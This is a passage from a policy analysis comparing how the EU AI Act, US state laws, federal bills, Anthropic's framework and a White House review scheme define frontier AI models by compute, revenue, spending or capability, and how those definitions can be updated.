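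Both proposals keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and the three-part definition of a foundation model. They differ from the state laws, and from each other, in how they use financial criteria. The table uses the definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
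|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a frontier model and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Trains a frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over 36 months |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over 36 months |

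The draft adds a minimum revenue requirement at the lowest tier, so a company with little or no revenue would have no duties as a frontier developer, whatever it trained. The FRONTIER Act drops that requirement and so covers such companies, but a developer must meet both revenue and spending thresholds to fall into the higher tiers. Spending is a better measure than revenue of how ambitious a company's AI work is. A conglomerate with $100 billion in revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years would be a large developer under California law but not under this bill.

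The joint test would still leave a laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing in the lowest tier, because it would fail the revenue condition. If meeting either the revenue or the spending condition were enough, the laboratory would be in the highest tier, but so would a company with $5 billion in revenue from groceries that had trained one frontier model. A test based on spending alone would put only the laboratory in that tier.

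A laboratory in the lowest tier would still face the bill's emergency power. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary also states that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft limited its own restrictions to three years.

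Both proposals have a drafting problem in how they count compute. They include any "substantial modification" of a model, but define that phrase as a significant change in how a company deploys the model, such as publishing its parameters or adding a feature. Publishing parameters takes no training compute, and a developer that resumed pretraining an old model could argue that this was neither fine-tuning nor a change in deployment. The states' phrase, "material modifications", has no such definition and covers resumed pretraining more easily.

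Crowell & Moring report that a Trump administration order set up a separate, voluntary system for "frontier models." The order sets no compute threshold and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses training compute, placing safety duties on developers of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The government's 2025 draft decree put that level at 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American states. The Korean rule refers to AI systems, whereas the European and state definitions refer to models.

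### Three models under the four laws

Suppose that three companies offer general-purpose language models in Europe and in all three states, and that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect:

- A large company has trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- A start-up with exactly $50 million in annual revenue has trained one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Another company has distilled the large company's model into a smaller one, using 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model matches the best model of a year ago.

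| Model | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Large company's model, 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can dispute it | Not a frontier model |
| Start-up's model, 2 × 10^26 | Presumed to pose systemic risk, but the start-up can dispute it | Frontier model, with the lower tier of duties |
| Distilled model, 1.8 × 10^24 | Probably presumed to pose systemic risk, because the original's compute counts | Not a frontier model |

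The large company must notify the Commission about its model. It might rebut the presumption, because a model roughly as good as last year's best is now well behind the leaders. The three states' laws don't cover the model, whatever the company's revenue, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that have already trained a frontier model or started to.

The start-up's model is above every threshold. Europe's classification doesn't depend on revenue, so the start-up would face the full duties for systemic risk unless it could show that its model was less capable than the leading ones. In the three states, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic reports and disclose safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or audit, and the main civil penalties don't apply to it. If a company with $500 million in revenue bought the start-up, the stricter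 state duties would apply from the next calendar year, even if the model stayed the same.

Among the federal proposals, the Great American AI Act draft would not cover the start-up, because it requires revenue of more than $50 million and the start-up has exactly $50 million. The FRONTIER Act would cover it, and would treat it as a large developer if its revenue over three years exceeded $50 million, which is likely, and it had spent at least $1 billion on AI.

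Whether the distilled model exceeds the European threshold depends on which compute the law counts. Its own training and the compute that the original model used to write the training text total 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Adding the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model brings the total to about 4.6 × 10^25, well above it. A company that had only bought access to the original model might not know how much compute was used to train it, and would then have trouble telling whether it had to notify anyone.

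If the original model's compute did not count, the distilled model would still be a general-purpose model in Europe, because its own compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. On a strict reading, it would not have high-impact capabilities, because it matches last year's best models rather than this year's. It would then enter the higher category only if the Commission designated it.

The state laws exclude the distilled model, since even the most generous count, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is less than half the threshold. The distilled model would probably still be excluded if the original had taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because distillation trains a new model rather than modifying the old one. A New York court would have another reason to read the law this way, because the legislature removed a clause on distilled models.

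Among the American texts, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 is the most likely to have covered the distilled model, because a model as good as the best of 2025 would probably have met its performance test. The 2023 executive order could also have covered the model, which was large enough at 30 billion parameters, if someone could easily have modified it to do serious harm.

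## What depends on the definition, and who can change it

Governments use the word "frontier" to decide which companies have legal duties and which models officials test before release. Companies and auditors use it to set the scope of pledges and inspections. A definition that works for one of these purposes can fail for another, because errors in classifying models harm different people in each case.

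### Legal duties

A company that a law covers by mistake has to write safety frameworks, file reports and perhaps pay for audits, even though its model could not cause a catastrophe. Maldonado calls this a "compliance tax". Customers may bear part of it through higher prices or delayed products. The public loses too, because officials reading a harmless company's reports have less time for dangerous companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this loss of time especially serious because the American government has so few technical experts.

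A definition that wrongly leaves out a model hurts the people who would suffer in an accident or attack, most of whom will never have heard of the model. It can also hurt the developer's own staff. California's frontier law, for example, protects whistleblowers only if they work for frontier developers.

The two mistakes can differ greatly in cost. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year per model, and the law aims to prevent disasters costing $1 billion, roughly where California's definition of catastrophic damage begins. Covering a model is then worthwhile if the duties reduce its yearly chance of causing such a disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. That is easy to believe for a model that is very good at hacking. But if the law covered all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, compliance would cost $154 million a year, and the law would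 have to prevent a billion-dollar disaster about every six and a half years to justify it. That figure also excludes the value of products that companies don't build because of the rules.

Training compute is the best first trigger for legal duties because a company has to know its duties before it starts training, but the compute threshold is hard to choose.

### The October 2026 dispute over 10^25 FLOP

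In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). Its proposed obligations would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework's proposals.

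The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked in a post on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the threshold at about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories would have an advantage because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than small developers.

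The objection is valid for a threshold based on compute alone, because 10^25 FLOP would cover dozens of models far less capable than the best. But the June framework has another condition, and the table shows how much difference it makes for four hypothetical companies.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Compute test alone | June framework |
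|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | $100 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Successful start-up | 5 × 10^25 | $600 million | $400 million | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with no sales | 10^27 | None | $3 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Company that distils other firms' models | 2 × 10^24 | $700 million | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

The small start-up is exempt because it meets neither financial test. The laboratory with no sales is covered because spending alone is enough, whereas California's revenue test would put it in the lower tier. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, applied the framework's figures to the industry and found that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would qualify.

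Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft keeps the financial tests, they largely answer Sacks's point about small start-ups, but not the point about competition. Huxiu similarly complains that a newcomer would have to pay for a safety team, outside evaluations and a reporting system as soon as it crossed the threshold, while the five established companies already have much of this.

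Sacks and Anthropic were also using different notions of the frontier. Sacks compared the threshold with the leading models, as a relative definition does. Anthropic's framework bases its scope on what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and notes that the compute required may fall. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 achieves about as much as 2.7 × 10^26 did in late 2023, more than five times the compute of the largest model then. A model just above the threshold could therefore be far behind today's leaders but well ahead of anything from 2023. Judging whether it could help cause a catastrophe requires tests of dangerous capabilities rather than a comparison with the leaders.

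Other critics thought the draft too weak. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Safety advocates argued that this would make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic had promised revisions by 20 October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino's statement mainly addressed these critics, and the thresholds it discussed were levels of harm rather than numbers of FLOP.

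### Government tests before release

When a government tests a harmless model before release, the developer loses sales while it waits, and users get the model later, including people who would have used it to repair software. A 30-day delay is about a third of the 93-day lead that closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, in early December. Rivals that skip the tests can use that month to catch up.

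If a dangerous model goes untested, the harm falls on the people and companies that someone uses it to attack. A developer can usually recover from a month's delay, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Tests for whether a model counts as frontier should therefore lean towards including doubtful cases.

A danger-based definition fits this use best because the model already exists. Officials can run a short test for dangerous capabilities and keep the longer review for models that score high on it.

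### The White House's secret threshold

The Trump administration chose a definition of this kind in 2026. An executive order signed on 2 June asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and does not let officials approve or block a launch.

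The order left the details to a framework due by 1 August. Three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. On 3 August an official announced that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

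The fullest public account is *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It describes a meeting on 4 August at which officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The government decides which models are "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmarking process. The Treasury and the Departments of War and Homeland Security led its design. The threshold, which is secret, depends on how good a model is at attacking and defending computer networks. Open-weight models are exempt for now, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported.

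Secrecy prevents developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold, and it withholds test tasks that might help attackers. But a company that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether its model counts. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Five Democratic senators had already asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

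Exempting open-weight models spares many small developers a delay. It also suits companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which argue that open models increase competition and help defenders. But the exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, given how well the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have made Moonshot, a Chinese company, submit Kimi for testing, but it could have invited American developers of open models to submit theirs. Because the scheme focuses on hacking, it also would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon.

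The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks, which would make wrongly including a model more serious. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees its model as a security risk. In late June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case.

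### Audits and company pledges

A company that undergoes an unnecessary audit loses money and some confidentiality, and takes up the time of scarce auditors. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist yet, although the framework would require covered developers to hire an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would read unredacted risk reports, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review, work that few organisations can do well. If dozens of unremarkable models needed such reviews, developers might turn to undemanding evaluators.

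An audit or pledge that wrongly leaves a model out most directly misleads the people who relied on it, such as a hospital that chose a supplier because of its safety commitments. Competitors that keep the same promise also lose, because they bear costs that the excluded company avoids.

Defining the frontier by relative performance suits these voluntary arrangements and directs scarce auditors towards the newest models. A pledge could continue to cover a model that rivals have overtaken until its developer withdraws it, so that it doesn't drop one that millions of people still use.

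### Who can change a legal definition

Voluntary bodies can change their definitions at a meeting. Legal definitions take longer to change, and the European Union and the United States change them in different ways.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a rule issued under powers in an existing law, without reopening the rest of the act. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. The act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would have reduced the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

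California's SB 53, by contrast, requires only an annual reassessment, as Maldonado points out. A review can recommend a different number, but the legislature would have to enact it. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency could have set new compute thresholds by regulation from January 2027, although only the legislature could have changed the bill's $100 million cost requirement.

Officials can still influence how SB 53 works in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies the policies should cover among the choices California faces early in implementation. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, but a change to California's would not carry over to theirs. If California acted alone, a model could be frontier in one state and not in another.

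Anthropic's framework proposed that a federal agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. The leaked draft bill seems to have been less flexible in other areas. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, who wanted at least "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

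### American agencies after Loper Bright

Congress could instead let a federal agency define "frontier model" and keep the definition current. The agency would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, issue a final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule took effect. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, getting from the proposal to the final rule takes several months to several years. For rules with large economic effects, a White House review typically adds several months.

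If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a compute threshold that was right when the agency proposed it would be about five times too high after 18 months.

An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the process in the law that gives the agency its powers, or set a deadline for the final rule.

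The Supreme Court made such definitions easier to challenge in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Until then, when a federal law was ambiguous, judges had to accept an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, a doctrine known as Chevron deference. Now they accept it only if it persuades them. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, warned that courts would play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain the development of AI.

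A case about electric motors shows the difference. Federal law lets the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the phrase leaves some cases unclear. In 2010 the department interpreted it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. In 2011 the court ruled for the department because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would probably choose whichever reading it found more faithful to the law.

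The term "frontier model" could cause the same problem. Suppose Congress adopted the performance test from the May 2024 version of SB 1047. An agency might calculate that 2 × 10^25 operations were enough to meet the test in 2027 and announce that figure as the new threshold. Unless the law explicitly allowed the agency to set the number, a developer whose model was just above it could argue in court that the agency had no power to do so.

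Congress can avoid much of this by stating plainly that the agency may define the term and update it. But if the law mentions only compute, the agency may be unable to switch to a better measure later. If the law lets the agency use any measure, opponents could argue that Congress gave away a decision it should have made itself. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for this reason only twice, both times in 1935, although some commentators expect it to become stricter. A safer law would state its purpose, name the dangers that matter and let the agency choose how to measure them.

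Loper Bright concerns federal agencies, so it would not stop California's legislature from giving a state agency the power to update SB 53.

### The warning from supercomputer controls

The United States repeatedly raised the performance limit in its supercomputer controls, but that could not keep them effective once the measure of performance became obsolete. A regulator that can change only the number of FLOP could face the same problem if FLOP becomes an obsolete measure.

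The Clinton administration made those changes to protect American computer makers. A company that a rule covers by mistake knows it and can lobby for a change, but people who might be harmed by a machine or model that the rule misses usually don't know it was missed. Revisions are therefore likely to correct wrong inclusions more often than wrong exclusions.

This bias matters more for AI, because a compute threshold may have to fall as training becomes more efficient, and few companies will lobby for that.

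### A capability definition kept current by a testing agency

Maldonado wants Congress to give the task of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models and works with some developers voluntarily. CAISI would consult industry to develop a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, and a process for updating it regularly. Sexton also favours a federal definition based on capabilities, with advice from CAISI and its counterparts abroad.

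Such a definition could cover a distilled model that was dangerously good at hacking and leave out a huge video generator. More efficient training would not make it obsolete. CAISI would have to keep its tests current as models improved, but it would be better placed to do so than a legislature.

The main objection is that the definition would take effect too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules are valuable largely because they help the public and the government notice dangerous properties as they emerge. A definition that applies only after those properties appear can't do that. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think such properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess. They add that researchers still disagree about how to measure these properties and which ones should cause concern.

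This objection is a strong argument against using CAISI's definition for every duty, but a weak one against using it for pre-release testing. CAISI would also need protection from pressure by the companies it consulted, which would have a reason to push for criteria that narrowly exclude their own models.

### A threshold that falls by formula

A compute threshold that falls automatically, an idea from Anderljung and colleagues, would avoid most of the legal delay. The legislature would write the formula into law once, so no agency would have to issue a new rule each year and the courts would have little to interpret. Developers could also look up the threshold for any future date.

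But the legislature would have to choose a rate, and researchers' estimates of how quickly training is becoming more efficient range from a little under twofold to about fourfold a year. The table shows how a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would change at three rates.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
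| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^22 |

After five years, the highest threshold is 32 times the lowest. At the fourfold rate, the threshold in a law meant for a few exceptional models would by then be slightly lower than the one the European Commission uses for ordinary general-purpose models.

A formula would also keep lowering the threshold even if compute became a poor measure, which would repeat the final failure of the supercomputer controls. It would work better as a default that an agency could override. The law could also set a minimum threshold or exempt small companies. Each of these additions would bring back some of the discretion and litigation the formula was meant to avoid.

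### Rules for developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that rules should cover developers based on their size rather than on any property of their models. One possible trigger is a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing. They compare this approach to financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly and American law often regulates the company. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

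They also argue that compute is getting harder to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious point at which training ends. A developer might also use a frontier model to invent a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design using compute below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model counts as frontier because a frontier model was used to design it. States with the same threshold could answer these questions differently.

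A rule that applies to developers rather than individual models avoids most of these questions. It would have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages a company's safety systems or steals its training methods.

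Small developers with dangerous models are the biggest problem for this approach. Spending is a proxy too, and it becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper. If training efficiency tripled every year, a developer four years from now could reproduce a model that costs $1 billion to train today for about $12 million, even if computing became no cheaper. Someone who fine-tuned an open-weight model for hacking might spend far less. Neither developer would reach a spending threshold set for companies like OpenAI.

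Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want such rules to be the only ones, and they think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Large developers are the best place to look for evidence about those risks, since they will probably be the first to build a model with any given dangerous ability. Regulators could then have a few years to prepare before smaller developers can afford to build a model with the same ability. To control these cheaper models, regulators would still need a definition based on what a model can do.
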